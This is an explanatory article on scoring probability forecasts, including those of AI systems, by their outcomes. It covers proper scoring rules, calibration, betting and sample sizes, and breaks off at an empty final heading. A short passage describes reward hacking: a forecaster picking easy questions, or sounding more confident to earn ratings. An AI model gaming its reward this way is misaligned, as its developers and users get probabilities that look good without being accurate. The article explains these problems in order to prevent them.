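# Scoring AI Forecasters by Realized Outcomes

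## Forecasts, outcomes and what users can see

A probability forecast gives a number for how likely a future event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 12% risk that a patient will die within 30 days. Weather services publish these numbers, bookmakers base odds on them, and some central banks collect them from economists. AI systems increasingly produce them too. Some are specialised statistical models that take in measurements. Others are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can search for documents, read news and write out reasons before giving a probability.

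People who rely on an AI forecaster want to know whether its probabilities are good, and its developers want to improve them. Both have to score each forecast against the event's outcome, and developers often use the scores to train the system further.

### One forecast, one outcome

The simplest questions have a yes or no answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe an event question as having a target, a rule for deciding the answer and a date on which the answer becomes known. The forecaster, a person or an AI system, uses only information available before the forecast is made and states a probability q that the event will occur. The question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone records it as y, with y = 1 if the event occurred and y = 0 if it did not.

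The event also has a true probability, p. If the same evening could be replayed a thousand times and it rained in 700 of the replays, p would be 0.7. Nobody can replay the weather or a patient's illness, but games can be replayed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, play it on many times and observe the whole spread of outcomes. Outside games, each event happens only once and produces one y, so a user sees q, any reasons given with it, and eventually y, but never p.

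Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry. If the true probability of rain, p, was 0.7, a dry day had a 30% chance of happening. That chance would be 50% if p was 0.5, and 10% if p was 0.9. Lower values of p make dry days likelier, so the dry day is some evidence that 70% was too high. It is far from enough to refute the forecast, though many people would call the forecast wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Ten dry days after ten separate forecasts of 70% would be much stronger evidence, because if p was 0.7 each time and the days were independent, that would happen about six times in a million.

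### Rain, a hospital death and a rate cut

How quickly such a record builds up depends on the subject, and three cases differ enough to be worth keeping in mind.

Forecasts of whether it will rain tomorrow are easy to score because the outcome is known within a day, a single weather station supplies 365 outcomes a year, and the forecast does not affect whether it rains.

Death within 30 days of hospital admission is harder to score. The developers must wait a month for each outcome, and they never learn some outcomes because patients move away. Doctors can also act on the forecast. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk of death and the patient lives after doctors treat them more aggressively, then y = 0. The forecast looks poor in the record, although it may have been good and prompted good treatment.

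The third case is a central bank's decision to cut interest rates. The US Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so a forecaster collects very few outcomes, and those are related to one another and to the rest of the economy. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply as traders bet that the Fed would stop raising rates. They were wrong, and a forecaster who made the same misjudgement would probably have been wrong about bond yields and mortgage rates because of it.

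The bank example comes from *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters". The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses that name for a select group of people with real forecasting skill. The same post describes a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Fed decisions. Ahead of the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI system dipped below 90% before it converged. The Fed cut rates. Good Judgment counts this as a win for its forecasters, who did come closest. But the cut fits a 90% forecast almost as well as a 100% one. If the true probability were 90% at every meeting, someone who always rounded it up to 100% would look like the better forecaster at about nine meetings in ten.

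### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

A longer record makes it possible to assess a forecaster's calibration, discrimination and overconfidence. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, rain falls on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Overconfidence means stating probabilities more extreme than the evidence or the observed frequencies support.

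The table gives invented records for three forecasters over the same 20 days, 10 of them rainy.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| B | 80% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| B | 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 99% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| C | 1% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Forecaster A has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its forecasts don't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. B also has perfect calibration, and it tells wet days from dry ones fairly well. C sorts the days exactly as B does, so it has the same discrimination, but it is badly overconfident. If these were forecasts of death and a hospital ward sent home the ten patients to whom C gave a 1% risk, two of them would die.

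Xu and colleagues say a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A forecast of a yes-or-no event is sharp when it is close to 0% or 100%. C is sharper than B but isn't calibrated.

A user who checks the forecast each evening may still prefer C. Each day B and C favor the same outcome, and they are right on 16 of the 20 days. C looks better on those 16 days because it gave the more extreme number, while B looks better on the other four. Whether a score ranks B above C depends on how heavily it counts those four misses.

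### From question to model update

In deployment, a forecast goes through several stages before the developer can learn from it, and each stage can fail in its own ways.

1. Someone writes the question. With loose wording, two honest people can resolve it differently, and Alexander complains about the gaming of resolution criteria on prediction markets, where people bet on such questions. Difficulty varies enormously too. As Harford points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), it is easier to say whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of October than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

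2. The forecaster states q. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the in-house AI entrants receive the question, its background and fine print, a summary of the news and the day's date. The instructions ask for the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario for each answer, and then for a probability. The danger here is leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster in a test or in training. A document from after the forecast date can slip into the search results, or the text on which developers trained the model may already contain the answer. A forecaster can also copy. Good Judgment cites the Forecasting Research Institute's own finding that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in front of it.

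3. The user makes a decision. A bare probability may not help much with that. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. Whatever the user then does can change the outcome, as in the hospital, and nobody sees what would have followed from a different choice.

4. The outcome arrives, and a resolver (a person, a data source or another model) records y. It may arrive years late or never, and the resolver can make mistakes.

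5. Someone scores the forecast, or the user rates it. A score needs y. A rating does not, and a user who rates an answer on the spot can judge only how convincing it seems. Harford remarks that experts and language models share a talent for plausible self-justification.

6. The developer updates the model. If the scores reflect luck, or the ratings reflect charm, the update teaches the model from those.

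That last stage usually relies on reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a procedure gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For a forecaster, the reward can be the score of q against y. On any single question, this reward pushes the forecast toward 100% if the day was wet and toward 0% if it was dry. If it rained, a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward than one of 70%, whatever p was. These opposing pushes balance only over many questions, and only if the scoring rule is a good one.

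Training on human feedback instead uses people's opinions of the answers, which they give by rating answers or choosing between pairs of them. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. They then train the main model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. People can rate a rain forecast, and developers can train the reward model on those ratings, without ever finding out whether it rained.

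Reward hacking is earning reward in ways that do not serve the developers' purpose in setting it. A forecaster rewarded for average accuracy that can choose its own questions could answer only easy ones, such as whether Scotland will be independent by October. A forecaster rewarded for high ratings could write more confident explanations without making its probabilities more accurate. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward.

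### How good AI forecasters are at the end of 2026

On general questions about politics, economics and world events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes their usual design as a frontier language model inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

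Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Harford gives the standings as of September 2026 on an index where 100 means perfect foresight and 50 is the score for answering 50% to every question. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score a little over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

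One weakness of the comparison is that it is indirect. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the July announcement of the result, acknowledges that the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, on different questions, and corrects for the difference with a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating, although they normally get their results through discussion and revision. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasting, but the objection is fair. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

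It is also unclear what ForecastBench measures. It generates some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, where AI systems have an obvious advantage in looking up numbers. It takes others from prediction platforms, and in July Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on these. But entrants can see the market's price for those questions. In a forum analysis of 527 forecasters as of August, Dominus (2026) found none that beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The finding of parity therefore holds on these questions, but both may add little to the market price.

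An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, but he regards such tournaments as nearer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. In a direct comparison over the summer, professionals still led, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

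None of this necessarily applies to other kinds of forecast. For numerical series, Xu and colleagues find no established advantage for language models over specialised forecasting models, and weather and health already have strong specialist models. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if one party wins the election. De Neufville lists overconfidence and occasional errors in applying probability among the remaining flaws of AI systems.

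Forecasters have persistently misjudged progress in AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, within the year. An AI system then solved one. One 5% event coming true doesn't refute the forecasts, and some experts doubt that forecasters misjudge AI progress at all. Alexander argues that they do because they have underestimated AI every year. The argument is reasonable, but the outcomes of questions about AI progress are correlated, much like those of questions about interest rates, so a string of misses on them is weaker evidence than the same number of misses on unrelated events.

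## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

Forecaster C, who stated 99% where rain fell on 80% of days, looked better than B on most evenings. Whether C also gets a better average score depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns a forecast q and an outcome y into a number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects no other report to score better on average than its true belief, and strictly proper if it expects every other report to score worse on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952 and the name, apparently, to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

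Some scoring rules are written as rewards, where higher is better, and others as losses, where lower is better, but the choice makes no substantive difference. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work uses losses, although Gneiting and Raftery used rewards.

### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (q − y)². Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is p and reports q. It expects a loss of (1 − q)² with probability p and a loss of q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

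p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't affect the first term on the right, because it doesn't contain q. The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The same algebra holds if p is the true probability. Then p(1 − p) is the expected loss due to chance, which even a forecaster who reports p can't avoid, and (q − p)² is the avoidable part. Over many questions, the forecaster whose reports have the smaller average squared distance from p will tend to have the lower average loss. A developer can also train a model this way without assuming that it has beliefs. If p is how often the event happens across cases the model can't distinguish, reporting p gives the best average score.

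The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who reports a probability q of rain scores ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which changes with q at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). That rate is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports p. Reporting any other q lowers the expected score by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

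The table shows the expected score for each of four reports by a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%. The last two columns are for rules that do not reward honesty.

| Reported chance | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) | Accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | −0.632 | 0.54 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 | 70% |
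| 90% | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 | 70% |

### Rules that reward exaggeration or ignore it

The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.7 on a wet day and 0.3 on a dry one. If the probability of rain is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, a straight line in q. The expected score therefore rises with q when p is above one half, making 100% the best report, and falls when p is below one half, making 0% the best. When p is exactly one half, the report makes no difference to the expected score.

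People can easily adopt the linear score by accident. The absolute gap between forecast and outcome, |q − y|, is one minus the linear score, so ranking forecasters by their average absolute gap rewards exaggeration. Taking the square root of the Brier loss on each question, to make the numbers easier to read, has the same effect. Gneiting and Raftery found a similar score in meteorology, a "probability score" from 1999 that adds up the probability placed close to the observed value, and it is not proper either. User ratings can also reward exaggeration when people give the most credit to whoever sounded surest of the right answer.

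Accuracy after rounding treats every forecast above 50% as a yes and every forecast below it as a no, then counts the correct answers. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects to be right 70% of the time whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%. The rule is proper because no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because some other reports do equally well. Accuracy remains very popular. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences held in 2024. At two of them, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no prediction reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used proper scores such as Brier or log.

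These rules rank the three rain forecasters differently. The linear score puts C first, with 0.79 against 0.68 for B and 0.50 for A. B and C tie on accuracy. The Brier and log scores, which are both strictly proper, put B first but order the other two differently. The Brier scores are 0.160 for B, 0.196 for C and 0.250 for A, so C ranks above A, who says 50% every day. The log scores are −0.500 for B, −0.693 for A and −0.929 for C, so C ranks last.

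### Why proper scores can disagree

There are infinitely many proper rules, and a graph shows how to construct them. The horizontal axis is the forecaster's belief p, and the vertical axis is the expected score, written as a reward. Each fixed report q gives a straight line, because the expected score averages two fixed rewards, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't, with weights p and 1 − p. Under a proper rule, the line for report q is the highest line at p = q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always a convex curve, one that bends upward or runs straight, and each line touches it at p = q. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) uses this picture to describe truthful scoring in general.

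Conversely, any convex curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 defines a proper scoring rule. The score for a report of q is the height of the curve's tangent at q, measured at p = 1 if the event happens and at p = 0 if it doesn't. The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight segments. Accuracy is not strictly proper because its curve is a V, so all reports on the same side of one half share a tangent line and get the same scores.

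The Brier and log scores differ most obviously in how they penalize a confident mistake. The Brier loss is at most 1. It is 0.980 for a failed forecast of 99% and 0.998 for a failed forecast of 99.9%, so the Brier score barely distinguishes them. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a failed forecast of 100% scores minus infinity, after which no later success can raise the forecaster's average. The failed 99.9% forecast alone loses about as much as ten forecasts of 50%. This severity suits a subject where false certainty is dangerous, but it also lets one mistake by the resolver ruin a good record.

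A less obvious difference concerns the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose a user acts, by carrying an umbrella or treating a patient, whenever the forecast is at least some threshold t. If a needless action counts as a loss of t and a missed event as a loss of 1 − t, someone who believes the event has probability p expects to lose (1 − p)t by acting and p(1 − t) by not acting. Acting has the smaller expected loss exactly when p is above t, so the threshold reflects how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. At a threshold of 2%, a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

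Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from some technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the cost at one threshold as

y(1 − t) if q is below t, and (1 − y)t if q is at or above t

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the threshold weights for the familiar rules as 2 at every threshold t for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score. If it rains after a forecast of q, the user goes without an umbrella at every threshold above q, and adding up the weighted loss 2(1 − t) from q to 1 gives the Brier score, (1 − q)². Accuracy puts all its weight on a threshold of one half. A rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds, however short, carries some weight, because any change in the reported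 probability would then alter a decision that counts toward the score.

The log weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 51 at a threshold of 2%. The Brier and log scores usually agree in the middle of the range but can disagree about rare events. For patients whose true risk of death is 1%, the avoidable Brier loss is 0.000081 for a model that predicts 0.1% and 0.0004 for one that predicts 3%, so the model that understates the risk tenfold scores better. The avoidable log losses are 0.0141 and 0.0092, so on the log score the model that overstates the risk threefold does better. Many hospitals would regard it as a serious failure if a model predicted no risk for all these patients, but its expected Brier score would be 0.0100, only slightly worse than the 0.0099 for the correct 1%.

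Neither set of weights necessarily matches the thresholds doctors use. Guidelines recommend tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, to women whose estimated risk is above a threshold, which different sources put at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The Brier score places less than 2% of its weight in that range. Flores and colleagues therefore propose scores that count only the plausible thresholds. For their version of the Brier score, they raise any forecast below 1.66% to 1.66%, lower any forecast above 3% to 3%, and score the results. They then subtract the score that perfect forecasts would get if adjusted the same way, and divide by the width of the range.

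They tested this on a breast cancer dataset with four models, one of which they had adjusted during training toward a 2% threshold. On the ordinary Brier score, the adjusted model was the worst, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the range from 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, with a loss of 0.000545 against 0.000662. The same reversal occurred with the log score and when they changed the range moderately.

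The narrow score seems right for choosing a model to guide this one treatment, but it treats forecasts of 4% and 60% as the same. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and a clinic that also wanted to tell women their actual risk would do better with one of the other models. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) starts from the same theorem but holds the relative seriousness of errors fixed and averages over how common the disease might be. That suits a hospital that knows how serious each error is and expects its patient population to change. A developer who doesn't know what users will do with the forecasts has a better case for the ordinary scores. Researchers have also compared five scoring rules as rewards for training language models.

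### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

An average score does not show why a forecaster did badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group together all the days with the same forecast. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

The calibration error is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in each group, averaged over all the days. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Discrimination has a minus sign because more of it is better. Base uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and it depends only on the events.

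Rain fell on 10 of the 20 days in the earlier example, so the base uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| B (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| C (99% or 1%) | 0.0361 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |

B's discrimination is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 on the days with high forecasts and the same on the other days. C's whole disadvantage is a calibration error of (0.99 − 0.80)² = 0.0361. Someone with enough past data could remove that error by reading C's 99% as 80% and its 1% as 20%, but no such correction would help A.

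Log scores can be split in a similar way. In the breast cancer data, Flores and colleagues compared a standard machine learning model with simpler statistical models that were slightly better at ranking patients by risk. The machine learning model still had the lower log loss, and splitting the loss showed that this was because its calibration was much better. The difference in total loss was tiny, 0.155 against 0.156, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that either model is superior. A measure of ranking alone would have missed the simpler models' worse calibration.

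Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because the base uncertainty can differ. In a town where it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who knows only that rate and always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09. That is better than B's 0.160, although B is far more skilful. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, the share of a simple reference forecast's loss that they eliminated. B eliminated 36% of the loss from always saying 50%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a probability other than the one it believes. Murphy had shown that for the Brier score this gain becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, so it is mainly a problem for short records.

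### Temperatures and other quantities

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the forecaster gives a whole probability distribution. The log score then depends only on the height of the distribution at the value that occurred. Some statisticians consider this a virtue, but a forecaster who put most of the probability one degree from the right answer may score no better than one who put it twenty degrees away. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that take distance into account.

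The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For every possible temperature z, the forecast implies a probability F(z) that the temperature will be z or lower. Once the actual temperature is known, each of these is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and the CRPS adds them up over all z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the observed temperature, and the bracketed term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in degrees, and lower is better. It is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite average. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a meteorologist can compare single forecasts with probabilistic ones on the same scale.

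Weather services usually express a distribution as an ensemble, a set of forecasts each describing one way the weather could develop. For an ensemble, the CRPS simplifies to the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random with replacement. With members at 18, 20 and 22 degrees and an outcome of 21, the first part is 1.67 and the second is 0.89, so the score is 0.78. A single forecast of 20 degrees would score 1. The first part rewards members for being close to the outcome and the second rewards them for being spread out. On average, the two balance when the spread matches the real uncertainty.

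The CRPS has become a standard way to train AI weather models. Earlier models learned by minimising squared error, which tends to blur the weather. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, a weaker storm spread across both tracks. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this smoothing also makes the members of an ensemble too alike, so the probabilities become unreliable. Their employer, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), trained a model on the CRPS instead and has run it in daily service since 1 July 2025, producing 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025).

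The new model improved some scores by up to 25% over the centre's physics-based ensemble, with the clearest gains in the upper air. It was worse for wind near the ground and for temperatures at greater heights. It was also underconfident for a range of upper-air variables, meaning its members were spread more widely than their errors justified. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because the model starts from the same deliberately varied initial conditions as the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. A model trained on a strictly proper score can therefore still be miscalibrated if something else in the forecasting system widens its spread.

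Google DeepMind also adopted the method. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a model called FGN on the CRPS at each location and compared it with GenCast, the company's previous best model. FGN had the better CRPS on 99.9% of the targets, by 6.5% on average. Some of this gain could be because FGN was trained on the CRPS and GenCast was not. But FGN also did better on measures it was not trained on. Its tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were roughly as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, though Alet, Price and colleagues attribute part of that to FGN's shorter time steps. Google says FGN is now the basis of its WeatherNext 2. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported a similar one-day gain over earlier models for its cyclone forecasts in general.

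During training, both groups generate only two ensemble members at a time, so half of the pairs in the ordinary CRPS formula compare a member with itself. This halves the credit for spread and pushes the model toward overconfidence. The "fair" version of the CRPS leaves out those pairs, but with two members its score is zero whenever one member is exactly right, no matter how far off the other is. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, avoid this by using a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

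The other difficulty is that scoring each location separately doesn't test whether the model captures how weather in different locations is related. Two towns may each have a 50% chance of rain, but their separate scores don't measure how well the model predicts rain in both on the same day, which is what matters to someone managing the river that runs through them. FGN still captured these relationships well. Alet and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a guarantee, that this is because all the variation in its 87 million outputs comes from 32 random numbers, so the model can hardly change the forecast for one place without changing it for others.

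The energy score is strictly proper for the whole map. It replaces the distance between two temperatures with a distance between two complete weather fields. Lang and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on the CRPS, on the energy score and on a version that scores small neighbourhoods. All three had broadly similar forecast skill, though the neighbourhood version did somewhat better in the tropics and the global energy score somewhat worse. Using a strictly proper score for the whole map therefore brought little practical gain in this preliminary test, which had a coarse resolution of about one degree.

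### Betting profit as a score

A forecaster can also bet on its forecasts, and people often consider profit the most convincing test. Profit is a proper score under one way of betting.

On a prediction market, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose "yes" costs m dollars and "no" costs 1 − m. A bettor who thinks the event has probability q spends the share q of its wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no". Its wealth is then multiplied by q/m if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Since a "yes" and a "no" together always pay $1, the bettor could get the same result by keeping some money back and betting only on the side it thinks is underpriced. When q is above m, it would stake (q − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on "yes". This is the Kelly bet, after John Kelly's 1956 analysis, and *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets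 with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

The logarithm of the multiplier is ln q − ln m if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − m) if it doesn't. In both cases, this is the bettor's log score minus the market's. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives this relation for a gambler and a bookmaker. On average, the bettor's log wealth grows only if its probabilities are closer to the truth than the prices are. A forecaster that copies the price has zero growth every time, even if the copied forecasts earn a good log score.

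Betting growth is also connected to losses at decision thresholds. *Every pooling rule has its world* simulated bettors who combined several forecasts. It measured how much more slowly their wealth grew than that of a bettor who knew the true probabilities. For one simple average of forecasts, the shortfall was 0.0891 bits per round. Adding up the extra loss from the same forecasts at every decision threshold, using the log score's weights, gave the same figure to four decimal places.

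Raw dollar profit behaves differently from a proper scoring rule. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the price is 60 cents. The table shows one bet for each of three bettors, who choose their stakes as if they believed different probabilities.

| Belief the bettor acts on | Share of wealth staked | Wealth if yes | Wealth if no | Expected profit | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
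| 70% | 25% | × 1.17 | × 0.75 | 4.2% | +0.022 |
| 90% | 75% | × 1.50 | × 0.25 | 12.5% | −0.132 |
| 100% | 100% | × 1.67 | × 0 | 16.7% | minus infinity |

A bettor maximizes expected profit by staking everything, just as a forecaster maximizes the expected linear score by reporting 100%. A fixed stake, such as $10 per bet, removes the incentive to stake everything, but then every belief above a market price of 60% leads to the same bet and the same profit. Profit becomes equivalent to accuracy after rounding, with the market price as the cutoff instead of 50%.

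Over a long series of bets in which winnings carry over, a bettor who exaggerates usually ends up poorer than an honest one, because typical wealth follows log growth. But the bettor who acts on 90% has a 70% chance of being richer than the honest one after one such bet, 34% after three and 15% after ten. Anyone who judged forecasters by profit after a few bets would therefore often pick the overconfident one. Log scores over the same bets would be just as noisy, since they are the same numbers in another form, but the honest forecaster has the higher expected score from the first bet.

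Growth matches the log score exactly only if the market also charges no fees and the bettor's own trades do not move the price. If the bookmaker takes a margin, the two contracts together cost more than $1, and spreading all one's wealth over both sides loses money. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) cites Kelly's advice to bet only part of one's wealth in that case. A forecaster with slightly better probabilities than the market may then make no bets, so it would have no profit record.

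## What a finite record of outcomes can prove

Under a strictly proper score, an honest forecaster has the best expected score. But a developer can observe only the average score on questions that have resolved so far. Luck affects that average, and its effect is usually large compared with the differences in skill that people want to measure.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% every day. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 80%. On a wet day, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.04, so the second forecaster wins by 0.05. On a dry day, they are 0.49 and 0.64, so the second forecaster loses by 0.15. On average, the second forecaster loses by 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01 a day. But the daily difference takes one of two values 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is about nine times the average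 difference.

Averaging over n independent days divides the noise by √n. Researchers commonly ask for a test at the 5% level, which wrongly declares a difference between equally good forecasters 5% of the time, and for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. To meet both standards, the gap has to be about 2.8 times the noise in the average, so

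n = (2.8 × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 660

One weather station supplies that many outcomes in under two years, but the Federal Reserve, with eight scheduled meetings a year, would take 82 years. With fewer outcomes, the exaggerator will often be ahead. It leads whenever rain has fallen on more than three-quarters of the days, and the probability of that is 70% after one day, 24% after 20 days and 11% after 100.

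The number of outcomes needed to tell two forecasters apart grows quickly as their forecasts get closer together. If one forecaster reports the true probability p and the other reports q, the number is about 31.4 × p(1 − p)/(q − p)².

| Forecast compared with a correct 70% | Expected Brier gap | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0400 | 165 |
| 80% | 0.0100 | 660 |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 2,600 |
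| 72% | 0.0004 | 16,500 |

Switching to the log score hardly helps, since separating 80% from 70% still takes about 600 outcomes. Showing only that the 80% forecasts are miscalibrated takes about 140, because the observed frequency just has to differ clearly from 80%. Showing that 70% is the better forecast takes more because the frequency has to fall clearly below 75%, where the two forecasts tie.

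These figures apply to one version of a forecaster. If a developer updates the model every month, most of a two-year record comes from versions no longer in use.

### Shared questions and correlated outcomes

The calculation also assumes that both forecasters forecast the same days. This removes much of the luck, because a dry day worsens both scores. If they forecast different days, each with a 70% chance of rain, detecting the same gap would take about 8,600 days per forecaster. The comparison would be even worse if one of them happened to get harder questions.

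Forecasters miss questions or join late, so tournaments adjust for difficulty. On Metaculus, the "peer score" compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question, so a good forecast earns little on a question that everybody found easy. But the same forecasts would earn more against a weaker field. Published scales can also shift. On ForecastBench, a change in the scale's reference point lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points in four months, while their difficulty-adjusted score stayed the same.

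Correlation between questions is a more serious problem. If the score differences on any two questions have correlation ρ, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from one language model. With a correlation of only 0.01, 660 questions are worth 87 independent ones. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here, so no quantity of such questions would be enough to separate 80% from 70%.

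The developer needs questions about unrelated matters, so that the differences between the forecasters' scores are uncorrelated from one question to the next. The outcomes themselves can be correlated. If a banking crisis surprises two forecasters equally, it makes both their scores much worse but barely changes the gap between them. If the questions come in unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between the score differences inside each group, about 1,850 of them give as much information as 660 independent ones.

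### Checking the scores as they come in

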